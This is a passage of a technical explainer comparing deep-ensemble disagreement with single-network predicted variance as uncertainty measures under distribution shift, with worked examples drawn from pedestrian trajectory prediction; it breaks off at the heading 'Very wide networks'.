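# Ensemble Disagreement and Single-Network Variance as Measures of Uncertainty under Distribution Shift

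## What is predictive uncertainty, and what should it do when inputs change?

Predictive uncertainty is a model's estimate of how far the true outcome may lie from its prediction. A weather forecast gives a probability of rain. Similarly, a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable weights learned from examples, can give a range of likely positions along with the path it predicts for a pedestrian. The range matters for safety because a car or robot given only the single most likely path has no basis for deciding how much room to leave.

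Engineers can obtain such an estimate in several ways. A single network can have a variance head, an extra output that predicts the variance of the network's own error. A mixture density network, also a single network, outputs several possible outcomes with a weight and a variance for each. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. Their disagreement, which is the variance of their mean predictions for one input, provides another measure of uncertainty. The difference between these methods shows mainly when the inputs change.

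Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) follows a common research set-up, in which the predictor receives 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and outputs a mean position and a region around it for each moment of the next 4.8 seconds. The planner, the software that chooses the car's motion, then keeps clear of these regions. In familiar traffic, small regions may be justified because the training data contain many people on pavements and crossings. The training data also contain cyclists, but nobody pushing a bicycle across a wide road far from any crossing. If someone does this, the network still outputs a mean position, as it does for any input, but the region around it should grow.

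A test car hit and killed a woman doing just that in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. The label then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" before changing to "bicycle". The software never classed her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each new label erased her tracking history, and for much of the approach the software predicted that she would stand still or keep to the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and the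 software's faults lay in its classification rules, so the crash doesn't test the statistical methods above. Still, the car kept its speed even though a run of contradictory labels within three seconds was a sign of an unfamiliar object.

### Distribution shift and the two kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and those that don't are called out-of-distribution. Shift can occur when a model is used in a new place. In *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022) trained on a selection of Singapore scenes with left-hand traffic and no roundabouts, then tested on Boston scenes with roundabouts. Shift can also occur over time, as when a hospital model from 2020 is used on patients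 in 2023. According to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), many motion predictors rely on the assumption that training and deployment data share one distribution, which rarely holds on real roads.

Distribution shift harms predictions and can also harm uncertainty estimates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain this with a coin. A statistician can use a series of tosses to estimate an interval for the coin's bias. If someone may swap the coin between tosses, past tosses give no such interval for the next coin, and assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult or even impossible. No method can therefore guarantee a correct uncertainty estimate under every conceivable shift. A realistic goal is a warning that works on the shifts a system is likely to encounter.

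Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could find the answer to the second in a dictionary. Similarly, a car that has driven straight up to a junction may turn or carry on, so a prediction based only on its past path has aleatoric uncertainty. If the junction is a roundabout and the training data had none, the prediction also has epistemic uncertainty.

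Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty has practical uses. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) proposes that an autonomous vehicle could use a rise in epistemic uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar scenes, then ask a human to take over. High aleatoric uncertainty at a busy junction is no reason for a handover, since it reflects the junction's ordinary unpredictability. The distinction also helps with data collection. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty beat labelling a random selection, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

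Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be told apart only "on a model and data basis and not universally", as Gruber and colleagues put it. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and count all other uncertainty as epistemic. On that definition, a fair die is purely aleatoric to an observer who measures nothing, but has no aleatoric uncertainty for one who measures its starting position and every rotation. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that, in practice, measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. A model that predicts a pedestrian's path from past positions alone cannot foresee a sudden turn at the kerb. Adding the direction of the person's gaze makes part of that randomness predictable, but the network then has a harder function to learn and needs more examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as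 the general pattern, in which extra inputs lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

Researchers also disagree about what the epistemic part contains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate approximation uncertainty (doubt about how close the trained model comes to the best one of its type) from model uncertainty (doubt about the choice of type). They argue that model uncertainty can more or less be ignored for very flexible models such as deep neural networks, provided the other assumptions of the problem hold. Gruber and colleagues reject this because it requires every relevant feature to be present and free of measurement error. Their position seems the stronger one for road traffic, where sensors miss some things and measure others badly. Missing inputs also limit ensembles, because networks that all lack the same input may agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement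 then gives no sign that anything is missing.

### Total variance in an ensemble

To quantify uncertainty, a network needs an output that describes a distribution. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives each network two outputs for an input x: a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which define a Gaussian, or bell curve. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean. One coordinate is enough to show the principle, but a pedestrian's position on the ground has two, so the variance becomes a two-by-two matrix and the interval becomes an ellipse.

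Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member m outputs its own mean μₘ and variance σₘ². Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the ensemble as a mixture with equal weights, as if one picked a member at random and drew the outcome from its Gaussian. The mixture's mean, μ̄, is the average of the members' means. For its variance, note that the expected square of an outcome from member m is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging this over the members and subtracting μ̄² gives

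total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

or, in words, the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means. This is a case of the law of total variance. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) proves the general version for Gaussian predictors and labels the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic.

The equation holds for any set of members, however accurate, but its two terms don't always measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024) calls the average predicted variance a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty, and says only that researchers interpret the disagreement as epistemic. This caution is right, because the average variance measures real noise only if the variance heads have learned it, and the disagreement measures lack of knowledge only if the members differ where the data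 don't determine the answer.

Consider five members that predict a pedestrian's sideways position in metres, each with a predicted variance of 0.04.

| Input | Members' means | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0, 3.2, 2.1, 0.4, 4.3 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 2.06 |

On the familiar input, the means average 2.0. Two of them differ from that average by 0.1, so the squared differences sum to 0.02, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.004. On the unfamiliar input, the means average 2.2, and the squared differences are 1.44, 1.00, 0.01, 3.24 and 4.41. These sum to 10.10, which gives a variance of 2.02. Only the second term, the variance of the means, changes between the two inputs. If the planner summarises the ensemble as one Gaussian, its 90% interval widens from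 about 0.35 metres either side of the mean to about 2.36 metres. Any one member used alone would give 0.33 metres either side in both scenes.

The constant 0.04 was chosen for the example, and the output of a real variance head can rise or fall on an unfamiliar input. The experiments in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* do use a constant noise variance, so any change in predictive variance between inputs comes from the variance of the means. Papers also differ in how they calculate the variance of the means. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) divides by M, as above, while *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) divides by M − 1. With five members, dividing by M − 1 raises the variance of the means on the unfamiliar input from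 2.02 to about 2.53, so comparisons between papers with small ensembles should account for the difference.

The single Gaussian only approximates the mixture. On the unfamiliar input, the mixture has five narrow peaks with gaps between them, and the Gaussian spreads probability over the gaps too. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accept this approximation because it makes intervals easy to compute.

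### Two demands on growing uncertainty

In the example, the total variance grew about 47-fold. Whether that is enough depends on where the pedestrian actually goes. A true position of 3.5 metres falls inside the wider interval, but one of 6 metres is 3.8 metres from the mean and falls well outside it.

To grow faithfully, uncertainty should therefore meet two requirements. It should rank inputs by error, with larger uncertainty for larger errors. Its size should also match the error, so that a 90% region contains the truth about nine times in ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly ran separate tests of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and of whether uncertainty rose on examples from a different dataset.

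Different uses place different demands on predictive uncertainty. In selective prediction, which Gustafsson and colleagues include in their benchmark, the system outputs a prediction only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. This depends mostly on ranking predictions correctly by uncertainty and choosing a sensible threshold. A planner that steers around predicted regions relies directly on their size. The controller of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues uses the predicted covariance in its collision constraint, so the robot can pass too close if the region is too small and may have to make needless detours if it is too large.

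### What the common scores measure

Coverage tests the second demand. It is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals:

coverage = (number of true outcomes inside their intervals) / (number of predictions)

Intervals with a 90% target are calibrated if their coverage is 90%. If their coverage is 60%, the model is overconfident, and if it is 99%, the model is underconfident. For two-dimensional positions, ellipses replace intervals. If the predicted Gaussians are right, the ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations should contain about 39%, 86% and 99% of the true positions.

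Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues applied this test to pedestrians in crowds, using a conventionally trained predictor named DSTIGCN. They averaged the absolute gap between observed and ideal coverage over 100 confidence levels. Across four datasets, the gap averaged 0.109 when the training and test data came from the same scene, and 0.196 when the test scene was held out of training. Because the gap is absolute, it does not show whether the regions became too small or too large, and results for pedestrians may not apply to road traffic. On the small ETH dataset, training on the other scenes reduced the average error of the mean predictions from 1.14 to 0.93 metres, because the larger training set reduced overfitting, but the calibration gap grew from 0.157 to 0.274.

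Coverage is an average, so a good overall figure can hide poor coverage on a minority of inputs. Suppose nine in ten inputs are familiar and their intervals contain the truth 98% of the time, while the intervals for the remaining tenth do so only 18% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the intervals usually miss the truth on the riskier, unfamiliar inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, the average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold for each input. A test of uncertainty under shift should at least report coverage on shifted inputs separately. Coverage also doesn't measure whether harder inputs get wider intervals. The simplest form of conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, gives every input an interval of the same length, so it can reach 90% coverage on familiar data without distinguishing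 easy inputs from hard ones.

Negative log-likelihood combines several things in one number. It penalises a predicted distribution for giving low probability to what happened. For a Gaussian and a true outcome y, leaving out a constant, it is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first part of the score penalizes a wide distribution, and the second penalizes an error that is large compared with the predicted variance. Lower scores are better, and a confident error raises the score much more than unnecessary width does. If the error is 2 metres, a variance of 0.04 gives a score of about 48.4 and a variance of 2.06 gives about 1.3. If the error is only 0.1 metres, the scores are about −1.5 and 0.4.

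Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that on average no predicted distribution scores better than the true one. It mainly tests whether the predicted uncertainty is the right size, but it also rewards an accurate mean, so one ensemble can beat another just because its mean is more accurate. Researchers also use it as a training loss, but *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* points out that minimising it moves the predicted variance towards the true aleatoric variance and leaves out epistemic uncertainty. A good score on familiar test data is therefore weak evidence about the quality of uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs.

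Testing the first demand requires a score that depends on the order of the uncertainties, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For out-of-distribution detection, AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Multiplying every variance by a hundred leaves AUROC unchanged because only their order matters.

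Itkina and Kochenderfer use AUROC to test both how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones and how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones. Their predictor chooses among 64 fixed trajectories, and a choice is right if it is the trajectory closest to the path the vehicle then took. Only the second test measures how well uncertainty ranks predictions by error. A network may predict correctly on an unfamiliar but simple road, where low uncertainty is reasonable, but the first test counts this as a failure to detect an unfamiliar scene. They report separate measures for calibration.

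Four inputs are enough to show how far the two demands can come apart.

| Input | Actual error (m) | Predicted standard deviation (m) | 90% interval, either side (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Familiar B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Unfamiliar C | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Unfamiliar D | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.32 |

The uncertainty rises in the same order as the error. Both unfamiliar inputs have higher uncertainty than both familiar ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. Yet every error is five times the predicted standard deviation, and coverage is zero. A system that only had to decide when to hand over to a human could work well with these numbers, but a planner that trusted the intervals would leave at most a third of the room it needed.

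Multiplying every standard deviation by five would bring all four outcomes inside their intervals without changing the ranking. However, engineers need known errors to find that factor. They can get these for familiar scenes by holding back some of their data. They usually have none in advance for the unfamiliar scene, and a factor fitted to familiar traffic may be far too small there.

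## Why can a single network's predicted variance shrink on unfamiliar inputs?

A variance head learns from the network's errors on its training inputs. Training does not fix its output on unfamiliar inputs, so the predicted variance there may be large, small or typical, regardless of the actual error. It can shrink because the network extrapolates a trend from familiar inputs to a region where the trend no longer holds.

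### How a variance head learns

The design goes back to Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994). They added an output unit for the variance to a network that predicts a mean. The unit computes a raw output, s, which can be any number. A variance must be positive, so they took the exponential of s, which makes s the logarithm of the variance. Other networks use softplus, log(1 + eˢ), which is close to zero when s is very negative and close to s when s is large. The exponential version is still used, for example in *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026), where a network for fusion plasma measurements outputs a log variance for every channel of a spectrum.

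Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, summed over the training examples. To find the variance that this loss favours, hold the input and the predicted mean μ fixed and let the outcome y vary. Write v for the predicted variance and S for the expected squared error, which is the average of (y − μ)². Leaving out a constant, the expected loss is

½ log v + S / (2v)

and its derivative with respect to v is

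(v − S) / (2v²)

The derivative is negative when v is below S and positive when v is above S, so the loss is lowest at v = S. At each training input, the best variance equals the expected squared error there. Nix and Weigend point out that training the variance unit is equivalent to training a separate network with squared errors as its targets.

The expected squared error is the noise variance plus the squared gap between the predicted mean and the true mean. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the predicted mean is 0.3 metres off, the expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A variance head can therefore capture some of the network's error as well as the noise, but only where that error appears in the data used to train it.

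A single network's predicted variance can work well on familiar inputs. Nix and Weigend trained a small network on 1,000 artificial points with varying noise and tested it on 100,000 more from the same range. About 67.0% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% were within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. On new points from real measurements of a laser's intensity, the shares were lower, at 63.1% and 88.0%.

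### Faults on familiar inputs

Large modern networks can fit every training outcome almost exactly, including the noise. The training errors then approach zero, and so does the variance that minimises the loss. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured this effect on QM9, a dataset of molecular properties. For one property, a network trained with the standard loss had a negative log-likelihood of 281 on test molecules. Multiplying all its variances by a single factor, fitted on 10,000 held-out molecules, lowered it to −1.94. The variances had mostly been ranked correctly but were far too small. Nix and Weigend had guarded against this by first training the variance unit on data not used to fit the mean.

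The loss can also damage the mean. Its gradient with respect to the predicted mean, which determines how strongly an example pulls on that mean, is

(μ − y) / v

An error of 1 metre gives a gradient of 25 on the predicted mean if the predicted variance is 0.04, but only 0.25 if it is 4. When a network has not yet learned a difficult part of the data, its errors there are large, so the variance head raises the variance, which weakens the gradient that would have corrected the mean. Nix and Weigend described this problem and avoided it by training the mean first, then the variance, then both together.

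*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed how severe this problem can be. A network trained with the likelihood loss on a sine curve with very little noise still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million updates, whereas training on squared error reached the best fit in 100,000. In a simulated task about a sliding object, the likelihood loss left a long tail of poorly predicted examples with high predicted variance. These were the most important examples because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

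Their remedy, the beta-weighted loss, multiplies each example's loss by v^β and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / v^(1 − β)

With β = 0, this is the ordinary loss. With β = 1, the predicted variance no longer affects the gradient for the predicted mean, as in training on squared error. With β = 0.5, the two 1-metre errors above produce gradients of 5 and 0.5, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to 10.

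Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. In the sliding-object task, this setting reduced the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, from 0.0192 to 0.0064. In a harder task with a simulated robot arm, the error fell from 0.00163 to 0.00096, and the average log-likelihood, for which higher is better, rose from 18.7 to 24.7. A loss based on Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme outcomes than a Gaussian, had a higher log-likelihood on the arm task (30.4) but also a larger error (0.00117). The beta-weighted loss is still a common baseline, and *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, compares its own loss with it at β = 0.5 and β = 1.

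Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the trap in their experiments, where they trained until the predicted mean stopped improving. They suspect that practitioners often stop training too early because they monitor validation likelihood. Early stopping may explain some failures, but it is unlikely to explain the network's poor fit to the sine curve, which persisted after ten million updates.

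The dispute matters little for unfamiliar inputs, because the factor v^β only changes the weight of each training example and leaves the best variance at each training input equal to S. Seitzer and colleagues accordingly claim well-calibrated uncertainty only inside the range of the training data.

### Beyond the training data

The loss is a sum over training examples, so an input that resembles none of them contributes no term. Two networks that predict the same means and variances on all the training data have the same loss, even if one predicts a variance of 0.001 and the other predicts 100 for an unfamiliar input, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a road.

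Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their networks predict how an action will change a simulated robot's state, and a planner uses these predictions to compare possible action sequences, many of which lead to states the robot has never visited. In an appendix, they explain that no term of the loss regulates the variance away from the training points, so its value there is undefined. They observed that it occasionally fell to zero or grew towards infinity, but they don't report how often.

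The structure of the network helps to explain both outcomes. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each one every output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a straight line from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves it cannot return, and because there are finitely many regions, the line must end up in one that extends to infinity. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) adds that trained two-layer ReLU networks become nearly linear a short distance outside the range of the data.

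Let t be the distance along such a line. Once the line has entered its last region, the raw variance output is

s = ct + d

where c is a slope and d a constant. With d = 0 and t = 10, a slope of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 give very different variances.

| Slope c | Raw output s | Variance with softplus | Variance with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 | 148 |
| −0.5 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

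If the output is in metres, a variance of 0.007 corresponds to a 90% interval of about 0.14 metres either side of the mean. The interval narrows again farther along the line. The predicted mean is affine on this line too, so if the true outcome follows a curve, the error grows while the interval shrinks.

Training does not determine the sign of c outside the range of the training data. The slope depends on weights fitted to familiar inputs, so it may continue the trend at the edge of the data. Suppose slow walkers often stop or turn, while fast walkers mostly keep going straight. Training errors then fall as speed rises, and the raw output slopes downward at the fast end of the data. Someone on an electric scooter moves faster than any of the walkers. If the slope continues, the network predicts a smaller variance for the scooter than for any walker, even though its training data contained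 no scooters.

A positive slope widens the interval, but not necessarily by the right amount. With softplus, the variance grows in proportion to t, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of t. Suppose the error of the mean increases by 0.2 metres per unit of t. At t = 10, the error is 2 metres and the standard deviation is 2.2 metres, which is about right. At t = 100, the error is 20 metres but the standard deviation is only 7.1 metres. With the exponential, the variance soon becomes enormous. Separately trained networks usually have different slopes for their means, so their disagreement can grow along the same line even without a variance head.

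Jordahn and colleagues identify a related limit in the unit that outputs the variance. Its raw output is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer, so if a change in those values raises it, the opposite change lowers it. The variance therefore cannot grow in every direction away from the hidden-layer values seen in training. Earlier layers can bend the input space so that the variance rises on both sides of the data, but this lowers the loss only if the training errors also rise towards both edges of the data.

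Nix and Weigend used tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1 and levels off for large inputs. Far along a line in input space, the network's raw output therefore approaches a constant, and so does the predicted variance. The variance doesn't collapse to zero or grow without bound, but the level it approaches depends on weights fitted to other inputs and may be lower than the variance on familiar inputs. Chua and colleagues used swish units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to it for large positive and negative inputs. The affine argument applies to their networks only approximately, though it fits both of the failures they saw.

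The argument also has limits for camera images. Hein and colleagues use it to prove that ReLU classifiers become almost certain of one class far from the training data in almost every direction, but they note that the theorem needs unbounded inputs and does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. An unfamiliar image may not be far from the training data along any line. Jordahn and colleagues discuss representation collapse, another mechanism that could matter for images, in which the hidden layers discard differences between inputs if those differences do not affect the predicted mean. An unfamiliar input may then produce nearly the same hidden values as a familiar one, and therefore nearly the same variance.

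### Limits on the predicted variance

Chua and colleagues dealt with the extreme values by limiting the log variance. They replaced the raw output s in two steps:

s₁ = s_max − softplus(s_max − s)

s₂ = s_min + softplus(s₁ − s_min)

The variance is then the exponential of s₂. The first step keeps the log variance below s_max, and the second keeps it above s_min. Both steps are smooth, so gradients can pass through. A small penalty keeps the two limits from moving beyond the highest and lowest variances found on the training data.

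Suppose those variances range from 0.01 to 1, so that s_min is about −4.6 and s_max is 0. A raw output of 5 now gives a variance of about 1.0 instead of 148, and a raw output of −5 gives 0.017 instead of 0.007. Chua and colleagues report that the limits helped significantly. This is plausible because a single extreme variance can distort a planner's comparison of action sequences. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* also suggests clipping the log variance, but to stop the variance from growing too large early in training.

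Neither limit shows that an input is unfamiliar. The network can give an unfamiliar input a variance of 0.017, close to the smallest it gives anywhere. Even if the variance rises to its maximum, it only matches that of the noisiest familiar situation, so a planner cannot distinguish a strange object from an ordinary busy junction. The interval is also too narrow if the error on the strange object is larger than any error in the training data. Chua and colleagues instead used disagreement among five networks to represent lack of knowledge.

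### A test on unfamiliar molecules

The predicted variance can also rise on unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the variances predicted by networks trained on QM9 could distinguish QM9 test molecules from 10,000 molecules in another dataset, Alchemy. Across ten molecular properties, the AUROC with the standard loss ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, so an Alchemy molecule usually received a higher variance than a QM9 molecule.

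The result depended heavily on the training method. In one variant, called Faithful, the variance loss cannot change the hidden layers that the variance head shares with the mean. Faithful's AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.82. At 0.40, the unfamiliar molecule more often received the lower variance, although that figure averages three training runs that differed widely. The networks sum a contribution from each atom to get a molecule's variance, so a difference in molecule size between the two datasets could affect all these figures. The test measured only how well the variances separated the datasets, and did not check whether intervals on the Alchemy molecules contained the true values.

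Jordahn and colleagues' method leaves the trained mean unchanged and fits several simple variance heads on held-out data. For one of the energy properties, it had a better negative log-likelihood than the standard loss on familiar molecules (−3.46 against −2.93) but a worse AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones (0.71 against 0.91). Someone who chose between the two methods by their scores on familiar molecules would therefore have picked the worse detector.

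## Why do separately trained networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs?

Training teaches every network in an ensemble to predict the same outcomes on the training inputs. On an input unlike any of these, each network's prediction still depends partly on its random starting weights, so the networks disagree. The size of the disagreement depends on those weights and on the training method, and it need not match the size of the error. Disagreement can therefore show that an input is unfamiliar but still greatly understate how wrong the prediction is.

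### The deep ensemble recipe

The default ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has five networks with the same architecture, each with an output that predicts variance. Building and using the ensemble takes four steps.

1. Draw random starting weights for each network separately.
2. Train each network on the whole dataset by minimising the negative log-likelihood, and shuffle the examples differently for each one. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel.
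3. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each training input x, make a second input x′ = x + ε sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and train on both with the same outcome. Each coordinate moves by ε, which is 1% of its range in the training data, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. For a new input, run all five networks and treat their Gaussians as a mixture with equal weights.

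The third step smooths the predictions close to each training input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it helped on some datasets but was not strictly necessary on all of them.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the recipe away from the training data by fitting 20 points from the curve y = x³ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. They compared the spread of five networks trained on squared error with a single network that had a variance head, the same network with adversarial training, and an ensemble of five such networks. The spread alone gave worse uncertainty than a learned variance. This makes sense because networks trained on squared error don't estimate the noise, so where they agree, their spread leaves it out. The ensemble improved on the single network, especially far from the training points. They compared the methods only on plots, without scores, so the test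 doesn't show whether the intervals were the right width.

Ensemble methods for other models often create variety by resampling. Each member gets its own dataset of N examples, drawn at random with replacement from the original N, so some examples repeat and only about 63% of the originals appear. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. Networks usually perform better with more data, and random starting weights already lead them to different solutions because the loss has many local minima. The researchers consider resampling a good choice for models whose fitting process isn't random. Resampling and random starts also detect different kinds of unfamiliarity, which is easiest to see in models much simpler than a network.

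### A line fitted to noisy data

Suppose 20 training inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the outcomes follow a straight line, and the noise has a variance of 0.09. The fitted line differs slightly from the true one because the noise would have been different in another sample. For inputs centred on zero, the variance of the fitted line at x is

σ² (1/n + x² / Σ xᵢ²)

where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of examples and the sum runs over the training inputs. Here the sum is about 7.37. The first term comes from uncertainty about the line's height and the second from uncertainty about its slope. A small error in the slope hardly matters near the middle of the data, but its effect grows in proportion to the distance from there.

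| Input x | Variance of the fitted line | Correct noise variance | Disagreement among refits with different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.09 | 0 |

The variance of the line grows about 69-fold between x = 0 and x = 5. A variance head that had learned the noise perfectly would output 0.09 at both inputs, because the noise is the same at both. That would be the correct aleatoric uncertainty, but it would leave out most of the total uncertainty at x = 5.

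An ensemble of lines can reproduce this growth without the formula. If each line is fitted to a resampled dataset, the slopes differ a little and the lines spread apart beyond the data. Adding fresh noise to the outcomes before each fit has a similar effect. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) fit each member to noisy copies of the outcomes, with a penalty that pulls its weights towards a random draw from a prior distribution, which describes the weights considered plausible before seeing any data. They prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, each fit is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible after seeing the data. With a very broad prior, the variance of these samples matches the formula above.

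Refitting the line to the same data with different random seeds produces no disagreement. The squared error of a line has a single minimum, so training reaches the same line whatever the starting weights or the order of the examples. The deep ensemble method would therefore estimate zero epistemic uncertainty for this model at x = 5 and everywhere else.

### Directions missing from the training data

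Random starts begin to matter when a model has more weights than its data can determine. Consider a linear model whose prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Trained by gradient descent on squared error, it changes its weights after each example by a multiple of

(prediction − y) × (x₁, x₂, x₃)

So every update is a multiple of a training input. If all training inputs have a third coordinate of zero, no update changes w₃, so it keeps its random starting value.

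Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0, 0) with an outcome of 2 and (0, 1, 0) with an outcome of 1. After training, every member has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, but each has its own w₃. All members predict 3 for the input (1, 1, 0), so they do not disagree. For (1, 1, 3), each predicts 3 + 3w₃, and their disagreement is nine times the variance of the starting weights. In general, once training has removed the error on the training examples,

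disagreement = s² × ‖x⊥‖²

where s² is the variance of each starting weight and x⊥ is the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data. For (1, 1, 3), that part is (0, 0, 3), and its squared length is 9.

The third coordinate could be the size of an object that a pedestrian is pushing, if nobody in the training data pushed anything. The members would then disagree about a woman pushing a bicycle, and would disagree more if the bicycle were larger. But the amount of disagreement would also depend on s², the starting variance the engineer chose. A starting variance of 0.25 gives a disagreement of 2.25, and halving the standard deviation of the starting weights reduces it to about 0.56, although the true outcome is the same. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero during training, would shrink w₃ in every member and could remove almost all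 of the disagreement.

This kind of ensemble fails to detect some harmful shifts. The input (10, 10, 0) is far outside the range of the training data, yet all members predict exactly 30. If the true outcome levels off for large inputs, they are all wrong. If each member trained on outcomes with its own added noise of variance 0.09, the disagreement at (10, 10, 0) would be 0.09 × (10² + 10²) = 18. The noise would not add any disagreement about w₃, because no outcome in the training data depends on w₃. Neither method detects a shift in which the inputs stay familiar but people start to behave differently, for instance after a change in traffic rules.

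### Members that continue in straight lines

A ReLU network is not linear, but far enough along a line in input space its predicted mean becomes affine, as the previous section explained. Take three members whose predictions agree at t = 0 and then rise with slopes of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. At distance t they predict 0.8t, 1.0t and 1.2t, so the variance of their means is

(0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3 × t² ≈ 0.0267 t²

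This gives a variance of 2.67 at a distance of 10 and 10.67 at a distance of 20. The standard deviation rises from 1.63 to 3.27, in proportion to the distance. Disagreement grows whether the slopes are positive or negative, unlike the interval from a variance head, which can shrink, because two lines with different slopes always separate.

Disagreement that grows in proportion to distance can keep pace with the error if the truth also continues in a straight line, but not if it curves. Suppose the true outcome is t³/100. At a distance of 10, the true outcome and the average of the three predictions are both 10. At 20, the true outcome is 80 and the average prediction is 20, so the error is 60, with a standard deviation of 3.27. At 40, the error is 600, but the standard deviation has only doubled to 6.5. In the cubic test of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, networks of this type must also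 fall behind the curve if the test extends far enough beyond the training points, even if their intervals cover it well nearby.

### Very wide networks

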